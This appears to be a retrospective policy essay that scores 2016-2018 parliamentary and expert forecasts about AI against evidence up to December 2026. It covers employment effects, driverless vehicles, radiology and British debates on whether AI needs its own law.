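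Researchers have since measured *exposure*, the degree to which AI could do or change a job's tasks. A highly exposed job can still survive. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could halve the time it took with no loss of quality. About 80 per cent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent had at least half. Better-paid jobs were generally more exposed, the opposite of what Knowles-Cutler and Osborne had told MPs.

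| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability, 2013 | Tasks exposed to language models and related software, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers | 0.99 | All |
| Short-order cooks | 0.94 | None |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 | All |
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | All |

The two columns measure different things, since a robot could cook without using a language model. Still, a writer who relied on the 2013 figures would have thought the job was very secure.

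British officials reached similar conclusions. A government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Service Industries* (2025) cites a November 2023 Department for Education report. The report found professional occupations more exposed to AI, particularly clerical work and jobs in finance, law and business management. In the House of Lords in April 2026, the minister Baroness Lloyd cited official analysis suggesting that administrative roles might change more than others. She also said that companies most often used AI, or planned to use it, in marketing, administration and IT.

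Nesta's reasoning failed because language models learned from millions of finished pieces of writing, without anyone having to specify what a good essay was. No comparable record exists of how to clear a table or repair a roof. Osborne came close to seeing this when he told MPs that people had long thought translation too complex for a machine, until researchers gathered enough translated text. If he had applied the same argument to other kinds of writing, he might have thought copywriters' jobs were more at risk and waiters' jobs less so.

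### What happened to employment

Neither the United States nor Britain shows any sign of the mass unemployment that some contributors feared. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and employers had shed 6,000 jobs that month (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). The rate was just under 5 per cent when the White House asked for comments in 2016, and had reached 10 per cent after the 2008 crisis. In Britain, about 34 million people were in work in 2025, up from fewer than 32 million in mid-2016, according to official surveys.

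Totals like these can hide trouble for particular groups, and most of the worrying evidence is about young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the same economists had put the gap at 13 per cent. They used payroll records covering millions of workers and adjusted for each company's general fortunes, so that a firm in trouble wouldn't look like one replacing people with AI.

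The 19 per cent is how far employment among these young people fell behind that of their peers, not the share who lost their jobs. If employment among their peers stayed at 100, theirs would be 81, and if it grew to 110, theirs would be about 89. Much of the gap could also come from companies that never hired a graduate, which is bad for the graduate but doesn't count as a layoff.

The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, compared hiring for permanent jobs in occupations more and less exposed to AI. It found that hiring of young people had fallen more in the more exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no fall in the total number of people employed. In Canada, by contrast, the national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen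 in jobs with little exposure, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026).

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman saw AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Frey and Osborne had given graphic designers' jobs only a 0.08 probability of automation.

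The bank also estimated that data centres had raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend. The difference between this figure and the layoff count does not show that AI has created jobs overall, because the layoff count includes people who have since found work and excludes jobs that companies decided not to fill.

British evidence on jobs themselves is thinner. The King's College London study found cuts to junior roles, which fits the American and French results. When a peer asked about contact centres, Baroness Lloyd replied in writing on 2 April 2026 that AI was demanding new skills and augmenting existing roles, and mentioned a new government unit on AI and the future of work.

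### Why the causes are hard to separate

These studies measure different things, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. The Stanford economists measured how many young people were in work, the French economists mainly measured hiring by firms, and Goldman counted the layoffs that companies blamed on AI. None found a collapse in total employment. They do disagree about whether AI explains young workers' difficulties, and the Canadian result is the main reason to doubt that it does.

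Suppose that youth hiring falls by 20 per cent in jobs exposed to AI and by 18 per cent in other jobs. AI can account for only the difference of two percentage points, and the rest must come from something that affected both groups, such as a weak economy. Someone who looked only at the exposed jobs would blame AI for a large fall.

Even a careful comparison can be misleading, because ChatGPT came out while central banks were raising interest rates quickly and technology companies were starting to regret hiring so many people during the pandemic. Programmers are highly exposed to AI and also work in the industry that had over-hired the most. Adjusting for how well each company is doing removes some of this problem, but a company that needs fewer programmers for other reasons will still look like one that has replaced them with AI.

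Companies' own explanations for employing fewer people are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. One chief executive may tell investors that the company is adopting AI rather than admit that sales are poor, while another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. Managers may also stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not it already can.

Economists disagreed about how automation affects jobs before language models existed. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence cited Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that industrial robots had large negative effects on employment and wages in the American areas most exposed to them. It also cited David Autor, who found that automation had often complemented workers and raised demand for them. Economists still disagreed about robots installed in the 1990s, so they are unlikely to agree yet about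 chatbots.

I think AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start office careers and has had little effect so far on the total number of jobs.

### Verdicts on scale, timing and order

The ten-year mark has passed for the evidence of June 2016, but not yet for the Lords' evidence.

| Subject | Claim | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Deloitte and Osborne: technology could automate about 35 per cent of British jobs in 10 to 20 years | Not yet due |
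| Scale | Businesses: tasks would change, with little net loss of jobs | Borne out |
| Scale | Susskind: many predictions of job losses are entirely unreliable | Partly borne out |
| Timing | Contact Centre Systems: 40 per cent fewer staff by 2020 | Not borne out |
| Timing | Contact Centre Systems: 70 per cent fewer by 2025 | Not borne out |
| Timing | Center for Democracy and Technology: AI would spread rapidly | Partly borne out |
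| Order | Deloitte: low-paid jobs are the most vulnerable | Not borne out |
| Order | Nesta: computers would struggle with creative work | Not borne out |
| Order | Osborne: algorithms can substitute for junior lawyers and accountants | Partly borne out |
| Order | PHG Foundation: AI can't easily displace manual dexterity | Borne out |

Businesses were right about the first decade, but the second could be different. AI systems in 2026 can do far more than those of 2022, and most British companies still don't use them. Employment usually changes slowly. Manufacturing's share of British jobs, for example, fell from nearly 40 per cent in 1901 to 9 per cent in 2011. Tony Prescott, a Sheffield roboticist, told the Commons that the effects would probably take several decades and leave time to adapt, and he could still be right.

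Contact Centre Systems deserves some credit for giving dates and numbers, which almost nobody else did. Its forecast implied 400,000 fewer jobs by 2020, half as many as Knowles-Cutler thought technology had destroyed in the whole economy in 15 years. But British employment was at a record high as 2020 began. The CCMA, the industry's trade body, maintained in *AI* that AI had not led to widespread job displacement. A trade body has reasons to be reassuring, but the loss of 700,000 jobs would be hard to hide. Goldman's findings on customer service suggest that the company did choose the right industry to worry about.

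The Center for Democracy and Technology was right about the public, since more than a billion people now use AI, but less accurate about companies. A minister who used Deloitte's list of retail, transport and catering in 2016 to decide whom to help first would have chosen mostly the wrong people, though better robots could still make the list look sensible by 2036.

In October 2017 the think tank Demos surveyed 1,234 British adults. Of these, 53 per cent saw no risk to their current jobs from AI and automation, and 35 per cent saw some. Most of the 53 per cent have been right so far, though probably more by luck than because they had analysed the risk.

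### The National Retraining Scheme

People who otherwise disagreed tended to agree on retraining. The Executive Office of the President called for "aggressive policy action" to help Americans whom automation would disadvantage. The British government announced a National Retraining Scheme in its autumn 2017 budget. Employers and unions would help guide the scheme, which would start with £64 million for digital and construction skills. Another £40 million would pay to test new ways of teaching adults.

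The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence thought the scheme could play an important role and wanted industry to match the government's £64 million. If 35 per cent of about 32 million jobs were at high risk, as forecast, that sum came to only about £6 for each job at risk. Susskind also doubted that retraining would be simple. He wrote that there was a large gap between the skills white-collar workers had and those they would need in the 2020s, and that it wasn't always clear how anyone could bridge it.

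The Department for Education opened the first part of the scheme, a website called Get Help to Retrain, in the Liverpool area in 2019. In October 2020 it merged the scheme into a broader National Skills Fund. The promise counts as "partly borne out" because the scheme existed for a while. However, it ended two years before ChatGPT was released, so it did not help anyone whose job a language model changed.

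Of the scheme's two priorities, construction turned out to be a safer choice than digital skills. In 2017 digital skills had looked like the obvious protection against automation, and techUK, the technology industry's trade association, had told the Commons that the country was short of programmers. By 2026, though, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, and British firms were using it most often in administration, marketing and IT.

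## Predictions about driverless vehicles and medical imaging

Forecasts about driving and reading scans are easier to check than forecasts about jobs in general, because it is clear whether a taxi has a driver or a hospital uses software to read scans. Driverless vehicles came later than their supporters hoped and still run only in certain places. In medical imaging, AI has become a common tool for radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, but it hasn't replaced them.

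### Forecasts about cars and lorries

The British government set the clearest deadline, aiming to have fully self-driving cars on the roads by 2021. Peers discussed this aim in December 2017, according to Parallel Parliament's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (Science and Technology Report) Debate* (2017). They were debating a report from the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's separate inquiry into driverless vehicles. The government presumably thought it could meet the date, although it stated this as an aim rather than a prediction.

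The committee's chairman, the Earl of Selborne, was more careful. He told the House, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2017), that any report that tried to forecast the pace of technology would "inevitably look rather stupid in years to come". His committee's report has aged well. In Lord Rosser's summary, also on Parallel Parliament, one of its main findings was that the government was too focused on driverless cars when the early benefits were likely to come in other sectors. Mines, for example, now run large fleets of driverless trucks on private roads with no cyclists or pedestrians.

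Industry witnesses were vaguer, and two of them made statements too broad to be proved wrong. Mike Hawes, who represented British motor manufacturers, said that the subject already affected cars, buses, lorries and taxis "to a greater or lesser extent", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The law firm Mills & Reeve wrote in its *Response to House of Lords call for evidence* (2016) that the technology could transform transport "in almost every context".

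The Transport Systems Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, warned that Britain faced "a potential skills gap of 742,000 people by 2025" in what it called intelligent mobility. But that sector was much wider than driverless vehicles, and because the centre called the gap "potential", a smaller one wouldn't have proved it wrong.

At least two people who wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Chris Nicholson of Skymind and a "Concerned Truck Driver", worried about drivers' jobs. Nicholson thought that driverless lorries would affect 3.5 million truckers and more than 5 million people in related jobs, and he expected the same for taxis and deliveries. Neither gave a year. A student, Harshit Bhatt, hoped that "someday" people wouldn't be shocked to see a driverless car next to them on the street, and driverless cars are now an ordinary sight in San Francisco.

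Vehicle companies made bolder predictions in public. In August 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021. It closed its driverless car venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Five AI, a British start-up that sent evidence to the Lords, gave up its plan for a driverless taxi service and sold itself to Bosch the same year.

### Where driverless vehicles had got to

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. The British target of 2021 was therefore technologically plausible, although Waymo's service covered only a small, sunny area with wide roads. By February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Baidu was giving about 250,000 a week in China by late 2025. New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars still make more trips in a day than these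 two services make in a week.

Wolfgang Wahlster, the head of the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that Germany held most of the world's patents for autonomous cars, more than the United States and China. The biggest driverless car services later grew up in those two countries, so patent holdings were a poor guide to which countries would lead.

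Driverless freight has developed more slowly. In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began carrying goods between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorry's manufacturer, though the software still did the driving. Aurora later added longer routes and hoped to have more than 200 driverless lorries by the end of 2026. So far the Concerned Truck Driver's occupation has grown, from about 1.7 million drivers of heavy lorries in the United States in 2016 to just over 2 million in 2024, by official counts. Nicholson's figure of 3.5 million also included people who drive smaller vehicles.

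Britain missed its 2021 target. In August 2022 the government set a new one, promising early deployments by 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Self-driving vehicles*. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and it makes a company, not the person in the seat, responsible for how the car drives itself.

The Act needed further rules before it could take full effect, and the government planned to finish these in the second half of 2027. Lord Hendy, a transport minister, explained in Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2025) that in the meantime the government had brought forward a permit scheme for passenger services to spring 2026. Waymo planned to launch in London that year. Even the earliest permits would come five years after the first target. In a written statement in December 2025, Lightwood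 (2025), another transport minister, was still announcing further steps to implement the Act. A speaker in a parliamentary debate in October 2025, reported by Westminster Brief, described the American roll-out as "far ahead of here".

### Forecasts about scans

Nicholson was more hopeful about medicine than about lorries. He thought AI would provide an "automated second opinion" that could catch doctors' mistakes. A program can train on more x-rays than a doctor sees in a lifetime, and it doesn't get tired at the end of a shift. This has largely come true. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

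The Royal College of Radiologists had a specific use in mind. Two people normally read each breast screening image in Britain, and the college told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that AI could replace one of them. About 2 million women had screening each year, and readers worked at a rate of 55 an hour. If that means 55 women, dropping one reader would save

2,000,000 ÷ 55 ≈ 36,000 hours a year

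That is the work of about 23 people doing only this task. It would help an understaffed service, but it would not come close to replacing the profession.

In November 2017 Hugh Harvey, a radiologist who had also worked for technology companies, told the Lords it would be "at least a decade" before hospitals routinely used deep learning in proper clinical practice, and that he knew of no examples at the time. He was too cautious, as every stroke centre in England was using AI to help interpret brain scans by autumn 2025, two years before his decade was up. Radiologists are among the leading users of AI in the NHS, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare*.

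Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, made a less striking but more accurate forecast at the same hearing. She expected trials first, then a few pilot sites, then gradual extension.

The best-known claims that AI would replace radiologists came from outside the inquiries. HealthManagement (2018) quoted President Obama as saying that radiologists "are losing their jobs to AI", and printed a reply that this hadn't happened and wasn't likely to happen soon. According to Hospital Healthcare, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists. He thought programs would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, and that hospitals should stop training new radiologists.

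The ten years ended in November 2026. In 2023 about 37,500 radiologists were treating patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed over 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 per cent more than when Hinton spoke. In Britain the Royal College of Radiologists put the shortage of radiologists at 29 per cent in 2024. The college has an interest in asking for more of them, but hospitals wouldn't be struggling to fill posts if software had made radiologists unnecessary.

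The Lords committee described an ordinary day in which a patient has a chest x-ray and hears straight away that it shows a mild lung infection. Software can now flag a suspicious x-ray almost at once, and in 2023 the NHS set up a £21 million fund to help hospitals buy such tools. But many patients still wait days or weeks for their results because a qualified person has to write the report. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, decided in 2023 that there was too little evidence to recommend AI for chest x-rays in suspected lung cancer outside research.

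### A trial in breast screening

The best test of the college's idea took place in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly divided about 106,000 women who came for breast screening into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every image as usual. In the other, software gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the images that scored 10, and one read the rest.

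Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group. Doctors called back almost the same share of women for false alarms, 1.5 per cent with AI and 1.4 per cent without it.

Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. The researchers therefore waited two years to count the cancers that appeared between screenings, which the first reading may have missed. The rates, published in January 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but AI was clearly not much worse.

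The trial is strong evidence for using AI with one reader in most cases, but weaker evidence that this would work in other countries, because it used one company's software and experienced Swedish radiologists. England is running its own trial with nearly 700,000 women. The college's claim is "partly borne out", because replacing a reader with AI has worked in a trial but isn't yet normal practice in Britain.

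### From a successful test to a service

Harvey gave the Lords an example of how quickly a test can succeed. The US National Institutes of Health had released about 100,000 labelled chest x-rays. Within two months, researchers at Stanford had built a program they claimed could diagnose pneumonia better than a person.

Harvey also explained that such a program might fail in a new place. One trained in India, where tuberculosis is common, would diagnose it far too often in Britain. Viscount Ridley objected that British patients happily take drugs tested abroad. Harvey admitted that he might be exaggerating, but still wanted tests on British patients. Research by Zech and colleagues soon gave him some support. In 2018 they trained networks to find pneumonia on x-rays, and in three of five comparisons the networks did significantly worse at other hospitals than at the original ones. The networks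 could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an x-ray came from, so they may have been using clues about the hospital as well as signs of disease.

Driving has a similar problem with rare events. Suppose that people die at a rate of *r* per mile driven. The chance of seeing no deaths in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*). To be 95 per cent confident that a driverless car is no worse than people, its makers need to bring this chance down to 0.05, which requires

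*n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates sooner. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. The company calculated that they had about 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had.

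A single unusual accident can also close a service. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the taxis. techUK pointed out that operators had tested in London since 2017 without serious incident, but a clean record over a modest distance can't rule out an accident this unusual.

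Witnesses in both fields worried about liability. The entrepreneur Mike Lynch told the Lords that resolving liability and insurance was "vital to allow these systems to actually be used". He was roughly right about cars, where removing the driver leaves no obvious person to blame. In hospitals a doctor still signs the report, so AI spread even though liability remained unsettled. The Royal College was still asking for a national discussion of medical liability in its later position paper. Unclear liability seems to have protected radiologists' jobs more than it delayed the tools.

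Cost and preparation also slowed adoption. The Centre for Health Economics at York warned the Lords that money for AI would have to come from a health service already short of it. Harvey said that people paid too little attention to preparing data, much of which sat in separate systems and was of unknown quality. Martin Severs of NHS Digital added that hospitals would need to keep enough clinicians to take over the software's work if a power cut or a cyberattack stopped the machines.

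Both jobs also include many tasks that the software doesn't do. Lorry drivers check their vehicles, secure loads and deal with customers. Radiologists talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and teach. In a study of Canadian hospitals, radiologists spent about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, it would free 18 per cent of the working day. If the workload grew by 5 per cent a year, it would fill the freed time in about four years.

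Radiology secretaries did lose work to AI. Harvey told the Lords that he dictated his reports to a computer, and that speech recognition had almost completely replaced the secretaries over the previous 10 to 15 years.

### Why language was different

| Claim | Verdict in December 2026 | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| British government: fully self-driving cars on the roads by 2021 (an aim) | Not borne out | Too early |
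| Transport Systems Catapult: potential skills gap of 742,000 by 2025 | Too vague to score | – |
| Nicholson: driverless lorries will affect 3.5 million truckers | Too vague to score | – |
| Nicholson: AI as a second opinion for doctors | Borne out | – |
| Royal College of Radiologists: AI could replace one of two breast screening readers | Partly borne out | – |
| Harvey: at least ten years before routine use of deep learning | Not borne out | Too late |
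| Caldicott: trials, then pilots, then gradual extension | Borne out | – |

People expected driverless cars too soon and capable language models too late or not at all. This is partly because the forecasts were about different things. The British target was for cars on public roads, which depends on laws, insurance and factories as well as software. Most forecasts about language were about what a program could do. Harvey's forecast, like the British target, was about use, but he still erred on the late side, probably because he was thinking of the obstacles to a new kind of medicine rather than of a tool that a doctor could check.

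Language models were easier to release to the public. OpenAI could put ChatGPT on a website without a licence, and people could try it on their phones that day. Users could correct or discard a badly written letter, which isn't possible when a driverless car makes a bad turn at a junction. The same model could also serve people in thousands of towns, while a driverless taxi company has to buy cars, find depots and get permission place by place.

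The difference is smaller where language models do more important work. Most British businesses still weren't using AI in 2026, although many of their employees could use a chatbot at home. A company that wants a model to approve insurance claims faces some of the same questions as a hospital or a taxi firm about rare mistakes and who is to blame for them.

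## Whether AI would need its own laws

Most people who advised Parliament on regulation between 2016 and 2018 thought AI didn't need its own law, or didn't need one yet. British governments have so far taken the same view, while the European Union passed a general AI law in 2024 and some American states passed narrower ones. The evidence was therefore a fair guide to what Britain would do. It is much harder to tell whether the advice was good, because nobody knows what would have happened if Britain had legislated early.

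The choice was usually between *sector regulation*, which leaves AI to the existing regulators of fields such as medicine, finance and transport, and *cross-sector regulation*, which puts all uses of AI under one law or regulator.

### The case for existing law

Peter Donnelly, who chaired the machine learning project at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to MPs that the risks, and the right response to them, were "application-specific" (Royal Society, 2016). A program that recommends films and one that recommends cancer treatments may use the same method, but only a bad cancer recommendation can kill someone. A medical regulator already knows how to weigh that risk, which a general AI regulator would have to learn to do.

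Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that one regime for all AI would be "inappropriate and impossible". Robert Fisher and six colleagues pointed out that most AI sits inside products that regulation and liability law already cover. Jerry Fishenden of the University of Surrey objected that if the law covered only "AI" software, some companies might stop calling their software AI.

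Witnesses from IBM, SAP and Sage saw no need for a new regulator. Javier Ruiz Diaz of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, agreed. He thought a new body might overlap with many others, and preferred that existing bodies learn about AI. In Washington, the National Science and Technology Council reported that people who responded to the White House's request for information generally opposed broad regulation too.

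The best argument on this side is that the law should treat different technologies equally. If a bank unfairly refuses someone a loan, the harm is the same whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network made the decision. A law against unfair lending covers all three, while an AI law would cover only the neural network.

Regulating AI by sector works well when each program does one job, but less well for a language model that one company trains and then sells to banks, hospitals and schools. Each regulator oversees the model's use in its own sector, and none is responsible for the model itself. Donnelly's letter described human-level AI as "still some time" away and dealt mainly with specific uses, so his advice about law depended partly on a forecast about the technology.

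### The case for waiting

The Law Society of England and Wales told the Lords that AI was "relatively in its infancy" and that it would be wise to wait and see whether the law had any real gaps. Kemp Little, a law firm, warned that technology moved so fast that a very detailed law could be almost out of date by the time Parliament passed it. Another firm, Baker McKenzie, wanted the government to act in stages, starting with ethical frameworks that would help industry regulate itself.

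Others feared that regulation could damage business. techUK told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that over-regulation at this stage risked "stalling or even stifling innovation", although it also called governance frameworks "vital". The roboticist Rob Buckingham worried about too much red tape "at the wrong time" for driverless cars. Joseph Reger of Fujitsu went furthest, telling the Lords that AI was a competitive race and needed no regulation. He said governments generally like to regulate, but hoped Britain's might be an exception.

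Lawmakers have a good reason to wait when knowledge is improving quickly. A law drafted in 2017 would probably have dealt with driverless cars and biased scoring systems but not chatbots. Lawmakers would then have had to amend it or stretch its definitions to cover products that nobody had in mind when it was drafted.

A year earlier, the Law Society itself had given MPs the best reason against waiting. It wrote that if Parliament leaves a question to the courts, judges can develop the law only after something has gone wrong, which can be expensive and stressful for those affected.

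### The case for a new law or regulator

Alan Winfield, a professor at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, made the most careful case for new regulation in *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*. He argued that people trust airliners partly because a tough regulator certifies them before they fly and investigators find out why they crash. He asked whether there should be similar regulators and investigators for driverless cars.

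He then explained why AI would be difficult to fit into such a system. Engineers who test a critical system usually assume that its behaviour won't change afterwards, but a system that goes on learning does change, so the test results stop applying. And if a neural network makes a disastrous decision, nobody can find the reason by looking inside it. These problems undermine certification and investigation respectively, and aviation safety relies on both.

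The first problem has turned out smaller than Winfield feared, because most language models don't adjust their weights during use, although companies often replace the models. The second is still serious. Winfield also showed good judgement in May 2016 when he noticed that most work on regulation concerned robots, which are easier to define, and wanted more urgency about software.

Other contributors wanted a regulator. ORBIT, a British project on responsible computing research, told the Lords that AI changed too fast for ordinary legislation and that a regulator could develop and enforce standards. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, asked for an independent body to examine algorithms. Bristows, a law firm, thought regulation would help companies sell AI, because the public trusts a risky industry more when it is well regulated.

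The case for new regulation was vague. The Lords committee noted that few witnesses said clearly what specific regulation it should consider. Winfield acknowledged this and asked for a group, perhaps a Royal Commission, to work out which regulators the country needed.

### Forecasts hidden in the advice

Advice to leave AI to existing regulators makes sense only if those regulators will have the staff and powers to deal with it. Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, told the Lords committee that preparing for new data protection law was "a little like changing a tyre on a moving car". The committee recognised this risk and recommended asking the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, how to fund regulators properly.

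Progress since then has been patchy. In 2024 another Lords committee was still seeking powers for some regulators to investigate and punish, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 regulators asking them to publish plans for AI. The same month, the Commons Treasury Committee concluded that financial regulators were not "doing enough" about it, according to the law firm HFW's *AI in financial services*. Financial regulators are powerful and well established, so if they are behind, weaker regulators in other sectors probably are too.

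Advice to begin with ethical codes assumes that companies will keep to them. Eileen Burbidge, a technology investor, told the Lords that companies with ethics boards and clear principles would attract customers more readily. But Mike Lynch thought voluntary measures were impossible because nobody had agreed what was acceptable, so people would answer the open questions differently. When the committee asked Timothy Lanfear of NVIDIA how the company made sure its staff followed its principles, he struggled to answer.

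Lynch was too pessimistic about whether companies would cooperate. By January 2026 the AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested more than 30 advanced models, mostly through voluntary arrangements with their makers. But he was right about the underlying problem, as a Commons committee that examined these arrangements in November 2026 put missing definitions of acceptable harm first on its list of gaps.

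Waiting also works only if somebody notices when to stop, but none of the lawyers who recommended it said what sign to look for.

### What the committees decided and what followed

In 2016 the Commons committee concluded that it was "too soon" to set rules for the whole field. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute to establish principles and advise on any limits the law should set. The commission would include lawyers, philosophers and members of the public as well as scientists.

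The Lords reached a similar view in 2018. They wrote that AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage" and that existing regulators were best placed to deal with their own sectors. They also proposed a code that companies could sign, with five principles:

1. AI should serve the common good and benefit humanity.
2. It should be intelligible and fair.
3. It should not weaken people's data rights or privacy.
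4. Everyone should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI.
5. Nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Standing Commission on AI (2016) | The government never set it up |
| No general AI law for now (2018) | Still government policy in December 2026 |
| Enough money and powers for existing regulators (2018) | Partly done |
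| An AI code for companies in every sector (2018) | The government issued principles for regulators in 2023 instead |
| A global summit in London by the end of 2019 (2018) | Britain held one at Bletchley Park in November 2023 |

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government announced in 2017, came closest to the commission the Commons committee had proposed. The government said it would give the Centre a basis in law "in due course", but never did. The Centre published useful work on subjects such as biased algorithms. By 2024, when the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, it was a team within the science department. The AI Council, a group of outside experts, advised ministers from 2019 to 2023.

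Like the Lords' principles, the 2023 principles numbered five and covered fairness and transparency. But regulators were left to interpret them and had no legal duty to apply them. The 2023 principles also left out the Lords' rule against giving AI the power to hurt or deceive people.

The summit took place four years later than the Lords had proposed and had a different purpose from the common framework for ethical AI they had wanted. At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, a kind of risk the Lords had played down in 2018. Britain also set up the body that became the AI Security Institute.

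### Lord Clement-Jones looks back

Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee, was by 2026 one of the most vocal supporters of a binding law. In a January debate he told peers that "voluntary approaches are failing" and asked whether sector regulation gave a "free pass" to the developers of general AI (Clement-Jones (2026), in *AI Systems*). The minister, Lord Leong, replied that AI has many layers, from data centres to models to applications, and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

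Three weeks later, he said that his committee had recommended the "Warnock approach" and that "sadly it has not been followed" (Clement-Jones (2026), in *Superintelligent AI*). Mary Warnock led an inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research in the early 1980s. It settled the main ethical questions in public, and Parliament later created a regulator to apply the answers.

This summary credits the committee with more than it wrote. The committee's report included a box about the fertility regulator and called the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation a "possible blueprint" for an AI regulator, if one became necessary. But the committee also warned against turning the Centre into a regulator by accident, and it did not ask for an inquiry like Warnock's in its conclusions on regulation. Nick Bostrom's institute and three other groups made the clearest request for a "Warnock-Style" commission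 in their evidence to the Commons in 2016.

The committee's best-known advice was not to pass a general AI law "at this stage", and governments followed it for much longer than that phrase suggests. The committee had expected that its code might in time provide the basis for a law, but nobody ever produced the code.

The Warnock approach is also slow. The inquiry began in 1982, Parliament passed the law in 1990 and the regulator started work in 1991. A similar process starting in April 2018 would have produced an AI regulator in about 2027. The Warnock inquiry took only two years, though, so a similar AI inquiry might have reported to ministers before ChatGPT was released.

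### The British bill that hasn't arrived

Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In June 2026 peers asked why there was still no bill, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. Lord Holmes, another member of the 2018 committee, opened the debate. Earlier that year, in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) had rejected the "wait and see" approach and asked for a law covering every sector. Baroness Harding, who had recommended the fertility model to the Lords in 2017, again asked for a Warnock-style commission.

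Baroness Lloyd, the minister, answered that AI is a general-purpose technology and that regulators understand their own sectors, so most AI should be regulated "at the point of use". Her critics argued that because one model can serve every sector, somebody should check it before it reaches any of them. These positions are compatible, since a country can hold a hospital responsible for how it uses a model and the developer responsible for testing it. Lord Holmes asked what happens in an area with no competent regulator, which is probably the hardest question for the minister's side.

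The government's position shifted several times that autumn. In September a spokesperson said that ministers should not assume the existing framework would always be enough (Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026)). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then claimed that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the power stations and data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material can lead to a civil claim, but it is unlikely to be a crime. British copyright law also does little to restrict models that are trained abroad and sold in Britain.

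*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a new clause for a cyber security bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. This would be a large change if Parliament passed it, though a power to inspect companies is different from requiring them to submit every new model.

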